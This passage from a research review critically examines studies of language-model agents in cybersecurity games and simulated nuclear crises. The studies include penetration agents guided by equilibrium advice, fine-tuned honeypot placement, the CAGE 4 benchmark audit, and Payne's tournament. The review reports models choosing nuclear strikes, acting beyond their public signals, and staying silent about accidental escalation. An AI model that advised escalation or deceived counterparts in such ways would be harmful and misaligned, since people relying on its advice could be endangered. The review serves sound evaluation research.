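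Over the ten rounds, penalties fell for Claude, Llama and Mistral and rose for GPT-4o. Proverbio and colleagues interpret the falls as growing mutual cooperation. A small fall could also mean that one agent has begun to cooperate and the other is exploiting it, since the average penalty per agent is 6 when both defect, 5 when only one does, and 2 when both cooperate.

### Consistency scores

The team also gave each model scores for how much its results varied between repeated runs, between languages and from round to round. A higher score means less consistency. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scores for inconsistency across languages were 0.37 for GPT-4o, 0.42 for Llama and 0.79 for Claude, the highest of the four models. For the zero-sum game, the preprint by Proverbio and colleagues gives these scores:

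| | Mistral Large | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between repeated runs | 0.87 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Inconsistency across languages | 0.29 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o was therefore the most consistent model across languages in the prisoner's dilemma and the least consistent in the zero-sum game. The published article is contradictory about the zero-sum game, describing GPT-4o in the same paragraph as having low inconsistency across languages and as apparently the least stable model. It recommends GPT-4o and Llama for tasks that need repeatable answers, such as drafting incident response plans, and Claude and Mistral for exploring unusual attack scenarios. The prisoner's dilemma results support that advice better than the zero-sum results do.

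Some of the differences may also come from the temperature settings. The team used each provider's recommended default, which was 0.3 for Mistral and 0.9 or 1.0 for the others. A lower temperature makes repeated answers more alike.

A more basic problem is that consistency is a fault in matching pennies. When both agents play the equilibrium, each wins half the time and the variance of their payoffs is as large as the game allows, so this ideal pair would get the worst possible score for variation between runs. Two agents that never changed their choices would get the best score, although both would be completely exploitable. A security team may want the same incident plan whenever it asks the same question, but it doesn't want an agent that always guards the same server.

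Proverbio and colleagues conclude that such models are unsuitable as stand-alone decision-makers in critical systems, and that organizations should test them in every language they will use. Testing in each language is sensible even if some of the measured differences are noise, because it takes little effort. The broader conclusion is probably right for these four models, given how badly models of that generation randomize. But two games with no security content are weak evidence for it, and agents that can reason at length or run code might play both games differently.

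### Agents with an equilibrium as advice

A developer can avoid relying on a model to find an equilibrium by having a conventional program compute it. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, built agents that receive such a calculation as advice while they work on security exercises. The process is a loop:

1. The agent works on the exercise, and the system logs its actions and findings.
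2. A language model converts the log into an attack graph, a map of how an intruder could move from one part of a system to another.
3. A program computes the equilibrium of a game on this map, in which the attacker chooses a route to a target and the defender chooses points to inspect.
4. Either a fixed template or a language model turns the result into a short summary.
5. The system adds the summary to the agent's prompt, and the agent decides what to do next. The loop repeats after about 80 uses of the agent's tools.

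In one sample graph, the defender should inspect one point 67 percent of the time and another 33 percent, and the attacker should mix two routes in the same proportions. The calculation takes less than five milliseconds, so the language model takes up nearly all the extra time by drawing the map and writing the summary.

The advice depends on the quality of the map. The models' maps contained 70 to 90 percent of the key points that human experts identified. But the original version of this game uses estimates of how likely an attacker is to get from one point to the next. The new version replaces them with an "effort" score, based on the number of messages, tokens and dollars used between two events in the log. This measures how long one agent took, which may be a poor guide to how hard the step would be for a different attacker. The paper also contradicts itself on whether a high score means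 an easy step or a hard one.

#### A single exercise

The first test used one simulated exercise with a 40-minute limit:

| Advice | Successful runs | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% | $2.71 |
| Summary from a template | 3 of 15 | 20.0% | $0.32 |
| Summary from a language model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% | $0.12 |

The abstract reports that the advice raised the success rate from 20.0 to 42.9 percent, but those figures compare the two kinds of summary. The agent without advice succeeded 13.3 percent of the time, so the improvement over no advice is larger than the abstract suggests. The sample is small, though, with eight successes in 29 runs across the groups with no advice and with model-written advice. If the advice made no difference and those successes had fallen at random among the runs, the group with model-written advice would have had at least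 six of them about 9 percent of the time.

The cost per success fell 23-fold, mostly because each run became cheaper. The figures imply that a run cost about 36 cents without advice and 5 cents with a model-written summary, a sevenfold difference. The higher success rate accounts for the remaining factor of about three.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from game theory. Both kinds of summary used equilibria calculated the same way, but the template version led to only one more success than giving no advice. The model-written summaries may have helped mainly by giving the agent a clear account of its own progress. A useful control would be a model-written summary of the log with no equilibrium in it. The exercise also involved a single agent and no active opponent, so nobody carried out the inspections that the equilibrium assumes.

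#### Team matches

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then had teams compete directly. Each team had one agent that attacked and one that defended, and all agents ran on the same model. The two exercises, called Cowsay and Pingpong, were both rated "very easy". The table gives each team's wins and losses against a team without advice, and the remaining matches were ties:

| Who received advice | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost |
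|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19.0% / 23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25.0% / 15.0% |
| Both, with separate maps | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
| Both, with a shared map and context | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |

The researchers describe a consistent ranking with the shared-map team at the top. That team beat the team with separate maps in both exercises, by 55 to 15 percent in Cowsay and by 42.9 to 14.3 percent in Pingpong. In matches against the team without advice, however, it ranked third of the four in Cowsay and first in Pingpong. Each pairing supposedly played 25 matches, but most of the percentages don't fit that number. For example, 52.4 and 28.6 percent would be 11 and 6 out of 21.

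Sharing changed the strategic advice and also let the two agents on the team see each other's information, so its success could come from better communication. Advice for the attacker alone gave weak results, though these may not hold up. The researchers suspect that the attacker kept pursuing a recommended route after it had stopped being viable. This could happen because an equilibrium is a best response in the game that the program solved, and an opponent who repairs a weakness changes that game.

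Seven of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes both the agent software and the model tested, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They present the system as a step toward "cybersecurity superintelligence". Forty-four runs of one exercise and matches on two very easy ones are not enough to support that description.

### Training a model to place honeypots

Researchers can train a model to produce an equilibrium instead of giving it one. Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* for a zero-sum game in which a defender places a honeypot on a connection in a network and an attacker chooses a route to a valuable machine. Unlike Pawlick and Zhu's honeypot game, this one has no misleading labels, and the defender chooses only where to place the honeypot.

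Whenever a machine leaves the network, the available routes may change, and the defender needs a new mixed strategy, which a conventional solver can calculate. Sayed and colleagues used a solver to produce correct answers for networks of 8 to 25 machines, then fine-tuned six small open models on 1,047 of these examples. Each model received a description of the game, with its possible placements, routes and payoffs, and had to return a probability for every placement.

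The team measured exploitability in 1,524 other cases. To give a sense of the scale, in the paper's sample game the defender loses 500 points when an attacker reaches a target worth 100 without meeting a honeypot on the last step. The final two columns separate cases by whether the departed machine had been on one of the attacker's possible routes:

| Method | All cases | On a route | Not on a route |
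|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 9.1 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 216.8 | 433.0 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 257.4 | 479.6 | 128.4 |
| Equal probability for every placement | 479.9 | 450.9 | 496.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, not fine-tuned | 511.2 | 531.4 | 499.4 |
| Mistral 7B, not fine-tuned | 597.6 | 532.3 | 635.5 |
| Honeypots on the most central connections | 636.3 | 562.9 | 679.0 |

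Without fine-tuning, no model did better than equal probabilities, and that includes inexpensive commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Placing honeypots on the most central connections did worse still, because an attacker who knows this rule can go around them. After fine-tuning, five of the six open models beat equal probabilities. The best of them, Mistral, closed 56 percent of the gap between equal probabilities and the solver.

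That average combines two very different results. Mistral closed 83 percent of the gap when the departed machine had not been on a route, but only 4 percent when it had. The defender most needs a new strategy when a route is lost, but in those cases the other five fine-tuned models all did worse than equal probabilities, and three did worse than they had before fine-tuning.

Sayed and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that fine-tuned models learn which changes matter. A simpler explanation is that the models repeated answers they had seen in training. The team split its examples at random, so different departures from the same network appeared in both the training and test data, with an average of about four training examples per network. When a machine that was on no route leaves, every route remains, so the solution should often match that of a similar departure from the same network.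 Testing the models on networks absent from the training data would show whether they had learned anything more general.

The researchers chose how long to train partly based on results on the test cases, which tends to make those results better than they would be on new data. Even the best models returned a valid set of probabilities only 72 percent of the time.

The project aimed to replace a solver that becomes too slow for large networks. At the sizes tested, the solver took 0.1 seconds and the fine-tuned Mistral model took 2.8 seconds. Sayed and colleagues argue that the model would be faster than the solver with more machines and more honeypots, because the solver has to evaluate every combination of placements. But their calculation assumes a prompt that leaves out the payoffs for each combination, and the models in the experiment received those payoffs. For networks of the sizes tested,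 an agent that can run code would do better to call the solver.

### What a simulated-defense score measures

Exploitability has a clear meaning, but researchers can calculate it only when they can find the attacker's best response. For larger networks, they usually run a simulation and report a score instead. For teams of automated defenders, the simulation is usually CAGE Challenge 4, in which several agents protect a company network from a scripted attacker. The score starts at zero and falls as users lose work and services fail.

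*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited this benchmark using its two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Both learned by trial and error in the simulator, and neither is a language model. But the problems the audit found could also affect a language model in the same simulator.

The first problem is that when an agent is busy, the simulator discards new commands without an error message. Restoring a machine keeps an agent busy for five steps. If the discarded command was another restoration, the simulator still deducts a point, as it does for one that runs. The benchmark's published reward tables don't list this deduction, and an agent can't tell from the standard observations whether it is busy.

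KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because their developers added a check for busy agents. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell from about −136 to −282 per episode, even though it carried out the same actions. A language-model defender that used only the standard observations could lose points in the same way, and no one could tell why from the score alone.

The penalty for restoring machines also affects comparisons between defenders that wait their turn. It accounts for 41 percent of KEEP's loss and for 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL leads KEEP. The penalty is reasonable, since a machine is unavailable while being restored. But most of H-MARL's lead comes from restoring fewer machines, while a reader of the leaderboard would probably assume it comes from stopping more attacks.

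The second problem is chance. The official evaluation fixes the random events in the network but not the defender's own random choices, which for KEEP account for about 89 percent of the variation between episodes. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between first and second place on the leaderboard. Two runs of the same defender differed by as much as 14.9 points.

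The audit also shows how a simulator fault can mislead researchers about a defender. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple supervisor that saw the true state of the network and ordered restorations. Against a more destructive attacker, it recovered 49 percent of the additional losses with KEEP but only 14 percent with H-MARL, so H-MARL seemed much harder to direct. When they made the supervisor wait until an agent was free, recovery rose to 67 percent with KEEP and 59 percent with H-MARL, narrowing the gap from about 35 percentage points to about nine. The audit does not establish whether the remaining difference is real.

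A CAGE 4 score measures a defender's performance against one scripted attacker. Against a more destructive attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote by hand, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. They did not search for the defenders' weaknesses when writing it, so an attacker that adapted to either defender could do even more damage.

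## Simulated international crises

Researchers have language-model agents play the leaders of rival states. Each turn, the agents choose actions, often from a list ranging from surrender to nuclear war. The researchers measure escalation, meaning moves to more severe hostile actions.

### Why a crisis has no agreed equilibrium

A payoff matrix lists what every outcome is worth to each player, so anyone can calculate best responses and equilibria. Even Chupilkin's security-dilemma game, which gave no numbers, ranked the outcomes. A crisis simulation usually ranks only the actions, by severity. The strategist Herman Kahn popularized ranking actions this way in 1965 with a 44-rung "escalation ladder."

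Ranking actions by severity doesn't show which ones a leader should prefer. A nuclear strike on a military base is more severe than a border raid, but that ranking doesn't determine how much territory a leader should give up to avoid ordering the strike. Without such values, there is no best response to calculate and no agreed equilibrium, so two experts can disagree about whether the same move was reckless or necessary.

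In crisis simulations, unlike in the earlier games, players can also announce an intention and then do something else, and an accident can turn a player's choice into a more severe action.

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues published an early simulation of eight invented nations, using off-the-shelf models to study the risk of escalation (Stanford HAI policy brief). According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

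### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total and involved 658 individual choices.

The models chose from 30 actions. They saw only verbal descriptions, while the program used hidden numbers:

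| Type of action | Options | Hidden values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts (−38) |
| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their original positions |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Full-scale assault (80) |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Tactical strike on a military target (450) |
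| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Target major cities and demand surrender (850) |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | Attack the capital and population centers |

Each turn had the same steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match.
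4. The program revealed both actions and updated the balance of territory and the strength of each side's forces.

The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Nuclear combat also wore down both sides' forces. A strategic strike by one side gained territory like any other high action, and it resulted in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn.

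Payne modeled the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha, the aggressor in every game, had more nuclear weapons and a cautious, intellectual president with a moderate tolerance for risk. State Beta had the larger army and a dramatic, unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk.

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Most ended earlier because one side reached the 5-point lead, but otherwise the side with more territory at the deadline won. These are the models' wins and losses against each other:

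| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Press accounts give different rates of nuclear use and de-escalation, mainly because they mix up several measures in the paper:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% of games | At least one side made a nuclear signal or went further (125 or above) |
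| 95% of games | Both sides did so |
| 95% of games | At least one side took an action at 450 or above |
| 76% of games | At least one side took an action at 850 or above |
| 25% of responses | The opponent de-escalated after an action at 125 or above |
| 18% of responses | The opponent de-escalated after an action at 450 or above |

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* report the 95 percent figure for actions at 450 or above. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses a separate 95 percent figure in its headline, for nuclear signaling. The figure of about three-quarters is for threats of strategic attack.

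Payne describes actions at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use, but that range includes two strategic threats, at 850 and 950, that involve no strike. He notes that such threats occurred three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. At most three of the 20 games with actions at 450 or above could therefore have involved threats alone, so nuclear strikes occurred in 17 to 20 of the 21 games, or 81 to 95 percent.

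Some of those strikes may have been accidents. One type of accident moves an action up a single rung, which turns a nuclear threat (350) into a strike (450). Payne counts accidental strikes together with deliberate tactical strikes.

A rate per game also sounds higher than a rate per decision. In an appendix, Payne counts 28 turns on which a model chose 450 or above and the game continued. Even if both players had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 of the 658 choices, or 11 percent.

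The de-escalation figures have similar problems. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary on his website, Payne (2026) says that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the paper, that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 of 28) in the appendix, without explaining the difference.

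Payne concludes from these rates that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. But the paper doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after non-nuclear actions, which is needed to support that conclusion. If they did so 10 percent of the time, a rate of 25 percent would suggest that the threats worked. The paper also reports that opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". It groups opponents who stayed at the same level with those who escalated, although a threat meant to stop an attack succeeds if the opponent stays at the same level.

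### Chosen and accidental strategic strikes

The game records three cases of strategic nuclear war, but a model chose only one of them:

| Model | Scenario and turn | Action chosen | Action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | First strike, turn 4 | Strategic nuclear war (1000) | 1000 |
| GPT-5.2 | First strike, turn 5 | Final nuclear warning (950) | 1000 |
| GPT-5.2 | Regime survival, turn 19 | Several tactical strikes (725) | 1000 |

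The accident rule produced the other two. Any action at 125 or above had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of moving up one to three rungs, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the affected player learned that the escalation was unintended. Some of the paper's footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but the main text makes clear that it didn't.

Payne sees this as evidence that GPT-5.2 kept a final limit even under extreme pressure. The model did choose to stay within that limit, but the limit offered little protection. Choosing 950 carries a 5 to 15 percent chance of strategic war, because 950 is one rung below the top and any accident there leads to war at that level.

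The two strategic strikes in the first-strike scenario probably belong to the same game, since both involved Gemini and GPT-5.2. If so, play continued for a turn after an attack on a capital and its population, and GPT-5.2 issued its final warning in response to an attack that had already happened.

Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Staying silent may have been sensible, since a player could gain from looking willing to take risks, and an opponent could not check an excuse.

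### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. Its actions reached 450 or above in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Excluding the no-deadline game it played against itself, the counts are one of four and eight of eight. Chance alone would produce such a split less than 2 percent of the time.

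A deadline might matter because the opponent can't retaliate afterward, as in the last round of a repeated game. In one scenario, the side with more territory on turn 15 won a mining concession and the other side got nothing. A player who is behind on that turn loses everything by holding back, so if only winning counts, even a slim chance of success makes a nuclear strike the better choice. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way, writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat."

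The games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them. Both players read that "success requires decisive nuclear action" in the first-strike prompt and that "all options must be considered" in the regime-survival prompt. The games without deadlines used scenarios about alliances and rising powers that included no such suggestions. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The mining scenario is the best evidence that the deadline had an effect, because its prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons.

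A fairer test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Payne mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which the deadline wasn't enforced and GPT-5.2 held back, but he gives no figures for them.

The deadline also made GPT-5.2 hard to predict. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and expected nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead won outright by threatening strategic attack, which swung the score by almost 9 points.

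Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer. On this view, training sets a high threshold for escalation, but a deadline can push the model past it. This explanation fits the results, but so does the simpler one that GPT-5.2 responded to the stakes described in each prompt.

### Deception or measurement?

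Payne calls Claude cunning because its actions usually matched its signals at low levels but went beyond them at high ones. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time below level 200, and went further than it had signaled 70 percent of the time between levels 200 and 500.

Much of this pattern could arise because the study counts any action within 50 points of the signal as a match. A model that announced military exercises (40) and launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as matching its signal. A model that announced a forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and carried out a test explosion (250), the next rung up, would count as exceeding it. Grouping the results by action also affects the pattern, because severe actions will naturally include more cases in which a model went beyond its signal. Counting rungs instead of points and grouping by signal would give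 a fairer test.

Opponents saw the signals only after both sides had moved, so a false signal couldn't mislead an opponent on the current turn, though it could affect the player's reputation in later turns.

### The leader profiles

Payne calls Gemini "the Madman" because it often described unpredictability as a strategy. But according to his profile, State Beta's premier is known for unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing, and his style is "intuitive with bravado." Gemini used that phrase to describe itself. One of the quotations Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's approach comes from Claude, which was playing State Beta against a copy of itself.

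Payne argues that the profiles didn't determine the results, since each model played both states and kept its own style. The models did behave differently under the same profiles. For instance, in one game GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns. But the paper doesn't break down the models' behavior by state, and its accident data suggest that the state a model played mattered. State Alpha had 34 of the 46 accidents, which Payne attributes to its more frequent nuclear-level actions.

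It isn't clear which part of Alpha's role was responsible. Alpha was always the aggressor, and it also had the nuclear advantage, the weaker army and the more cautious leader. A study could separate their effects by swapping one feature at a time, for example by giving Beta's premier to Alpha.

### Is escalation a trait of the models?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, give a reason to doubt that it is. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson tried three versions, with a few runs of each:

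| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Players set their own goals | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
| Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red had to resolve the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

The apparent effect of the goal suggests that the same players can be peaceful or aggressive depending on what they are told to achieve. It also suggests that models can choose nuclear war without a menu full of nuclear options. But a few runs are weak evidence, and League and Dawson stress that they can't tell whether the goals or the free-form moves explain why their first two versions were calmer than Payne's games.

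Payne's game gave the players strong reasons to escalate. The scoring rewarded whoever chose the more escalatory action, and civilian deaths didn't count. Strategic threats gained more territory once either side had used a nuclear weapon. Several prompts included warnings that backing down would lead to disaster. Claude cited these instructions, explaining that its role as aggressor meant "I must press my advantage decisively."

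These incentives also help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, a result Payne finds puzzling and somewhat alarming. Conceding lost territory and gained nothing. A game that gave a ceasefire some value would better test whether models can concede.

Because the scoring gave territory to the side that chose the more escalatory action, Claude's wins in games without a deadline partly reflect its willingness to escalate further than its opponents. They don't show that Claude would manage a real crisis well.

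*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Models learn about nuclear strategy from books and official statements that discuss threats and resolve at length. There is much less writing on how to end a nuclear crisis or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

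This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training data, and it can't be the whole explanation. The models in League and Dawson's first two versions had presumably been trained on the same kinds of books, and they found peaceful ways out. The texts may instead supply the arguments a model uses once it has a reason to escalate in a game.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate two of these causes. It would use one model and one scenario, and vary whether players choose from a menu and whether the game gives them a goal. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough.

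However, the rules of Payne's game can't fully explain the models' behavior, since the three models played it differently. His results are better evidence of how these models respond to a game that rewards escalation than of how readily they would escalate elsewhere. By contrast, RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other model simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemate was the most common outcome.

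### Assigned countries and later models

There seems to be no published repeat of Payne's tournament with newer models. The closest study, an August 2026 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model advised a state on a single decision, with no opponent and no score. The 76 escalation scenarios had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

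The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of their answers, mostly as threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation (58 percent). GPT-5.2 therefore recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9 percent of its answers, yet it reached 450 or above in every one of Payne's deadline games.

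Part of the gap arises because one rate counts decisions and the other counts games. Payne's games had about 31 choices each. If every choice had a 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap could come from differences in the rules, opponents or scenarios, or from one escalation leading to another.

Jensen and colleagues also placed different countries in the same situation. Payne and earlier researchers had used invented countries, so their results couldn't show whether a real country's name affects nuclear choices. The name did affect the models' choices, and seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The models may have been predicting what North Korea would do, or they may have judged that a weaker state depends more on nuclear threats. The benchmark can't distinguish these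 explanations or show whether the difference is appropriate.

The team also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in a language can strengthen restraint. Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

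The benchmark gives some evidence that models have their own tendencies. On the same escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. But individual answers were unstable. When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, with the options reordered each time, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of prompts. Playing each pairing once per scenario, as in most of Payne's tournament, is therefore a weak basis for describing a model's personality.

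### What a fair human comparison needs

No humans played the game in Payne's study, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons earlier and more often than humans in the same scenario. Payne compares the game's results with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders face consequences that players in a simulation do not.

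*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, is the best-known direct comparison of human players and language models. In its first version, 107 national-security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the team gave language models the same materials. Players first advised how US forces should act in the Taiwan Strait, including whether to let a new autonomous weapon fire automatically. They then recommended a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

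The study found considerable agreement between experts and models, but also significant differences. Payne's summary that models were significantly more aggressive is stronger than the study's conclusion. The game also had no nuclear options, so we can't infer from it whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models in Payne's study did.

A fair comparison would give people the same scenario, leader profile, actions and scoring as the models. If people also escalated, the game would be the likely cause. A 2021 study cited by Stanford HAI gives some reason to expect this. It found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

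A fair comparison between people and models would also require both to face the same opponents. In a 2024 Taiwan exercise, one US national security council consisted of people and another used AI. According to NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the team playing China was willing to move more aggressively against the AI council. The two councils therefore faced different situations, so comparing their decisions directly would be misleading. The team playing China was also American and may have assumed that Chinese leaders think as Americans do.

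The number of games also matters. Suppose people had reached 450 or above in 16 of 21 games, compared with 20 of 21 for the models. If people and models were in fact equally likely to reach 450, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 18 percent of the time. Researchers would also need to test many different people, because a few players could have unusual attitudes to risk.

Asking experts whether a model's behavior looks realistic is a less demanding test. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise that included this question, with an AI-powered adversary in an Arctic conflict between Russia and NATO. Experts can recognize a plausible Russian move without knowing how often real leaders would make it. Even human players are an imperfect standard, since League and Dawson point out that people are more biased toward action in wargames than in reality.

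## Risks when a persona drives strategy

Armed forces have begun to use language-model agents in planning and training, so a persona's effects can matter outside the laboratory. The US Department of Defense's Thunderforge program uses them for wargaming, campaign planning and resource allocation, according to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026). The Army War College (2026) describes using language models to create scenarios for a wargame in which its students plan campaigns.

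A persona that changes how a model plays can be useful. An analyst who wants to see how a reckless leader might act, for example, needs a persona that makes the model reckless. Problems arise when people attribute the persona's effects to something else, or when someone uses a persona to mislead others or to change an agent's behavior without anyone noticing.

### Assumptions that return as forecasts

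Suppose an analyst believes that a rival leader is reckless and writes this into the leader's profile. The model plays recklessly, the crisis escalates in most games, and the analyst reports that the rival is likely to escalate. Hundreds of games seem to support this conclusion, but they reflect the belief that the analyst wrote into the profile.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates AI companies, their funders and a regulator, and has a mode in which no language model plans the companies' moves. In that mode, the program searches each company's profile for words such as "aggressive" or "safety" and uses them to set how quickly the company changes its beliefs, at a rate between 0.10 and 0.20. Anyone can inspect and dispute that rule, whereas nobody can look up the rule a language model follows when it turns the word "aggressive" into conduct.

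Running more games doesn't correct an inaccurate profile. Suppose the profile makes a model escalate in 70 percent of games, while the real leader would escalate in 20 percent of such crises. The margin of error is about 28 percentage points after ten games and 3 points after a thousand, so the extra games only make the wrong answer look more certain. League and Dawson make the same argument about biases from training. Every copy of a model shares these biases, so analysts can detect them only by comparing the model with something else.

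League and Dawson's few border-dispute games provide some of the best evidence for this risk, since nuclear weapons were used only after the designers gave one side an explicit goal. In their games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. An analyst who checked that simulation against the historical record would have found it accurate, but apparently only because the model was reproducing history.

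Assumptions can also enter through the rules. *AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that the interaction protocol, the schedule of moves and the information agents start with can dominate the results, especially in simulations meant to inform policy. It also warns that plausible role-play doesn't show that agents behave as people would. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, cites a review of 35 studies that used such agents, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone to support their realism.

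Defenders of these simulations can reply that a wargame doesn't have to predict anything. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) note in *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames* that experts use serious wargames to explore the implications of decisions. If a model finds a path to war that no analyst had considered, analysts can judge each step on its merits, regardless of how often the path appeared. Chupilkin recommends such experiments for generating hypotheses but stresses that the agents are not human decision-makers. According to League and Dawson, AI players can also complete hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months to complete dozens.

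League and Dawson add that leaders will probably take advice from AI systems, so the systems' behavior is worth studying for its own sake. They agree with Panda and Reddie that games played only by models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight a war.

The defense is convincing for unfamiliar paths but not for probabilities. It also depends on the agents varying their play, which a strong persona can prevent. In the AI development race that Pham and colleagues studied, one sentence about risk made some models choose almost the same action every time.

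One safeguard is to document a simulation's assumptions. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, call for reports on how a simulation was developed and how people use it. *AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation* proposes describing each simulation as a partially observable Markov game, where each player sees only part of the current situation and the players' actions determine the probabilities of what happens next. Designers who describe a simulation this way must state what each player can see and when each one moves, so outsiders can question those choices.

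Documenting an assumption lets readers see it, but testing whether it is true requires outside evidence. *GPS-Bench* reconstructs political actors from public records and scores the reconstructions against what the actors did. This kind of test is harder for nuclear crises because there are few precedents, and a model may have learned from its training data how those ended. League and Dawson propose starting with the exact historical situation and changing it in steps to find where the model stops reproducing memorized history.

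*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) ties how strictly a simulation should be audited to the claim being made, the simulation's openness and the stakes. A simulation that suggests ideas for a classroom exercise needs less checking than one whose escalation rate will influence where a government sends troops.

### Hostile conduct that spreads between agents

A persona may also affect agents that don't have it. When one agent lies or defects, its messages and moves become part of the history that the other agents read. If this makes those agents more hostile, they could pass the hostility on to agents that never interacted with the first one.

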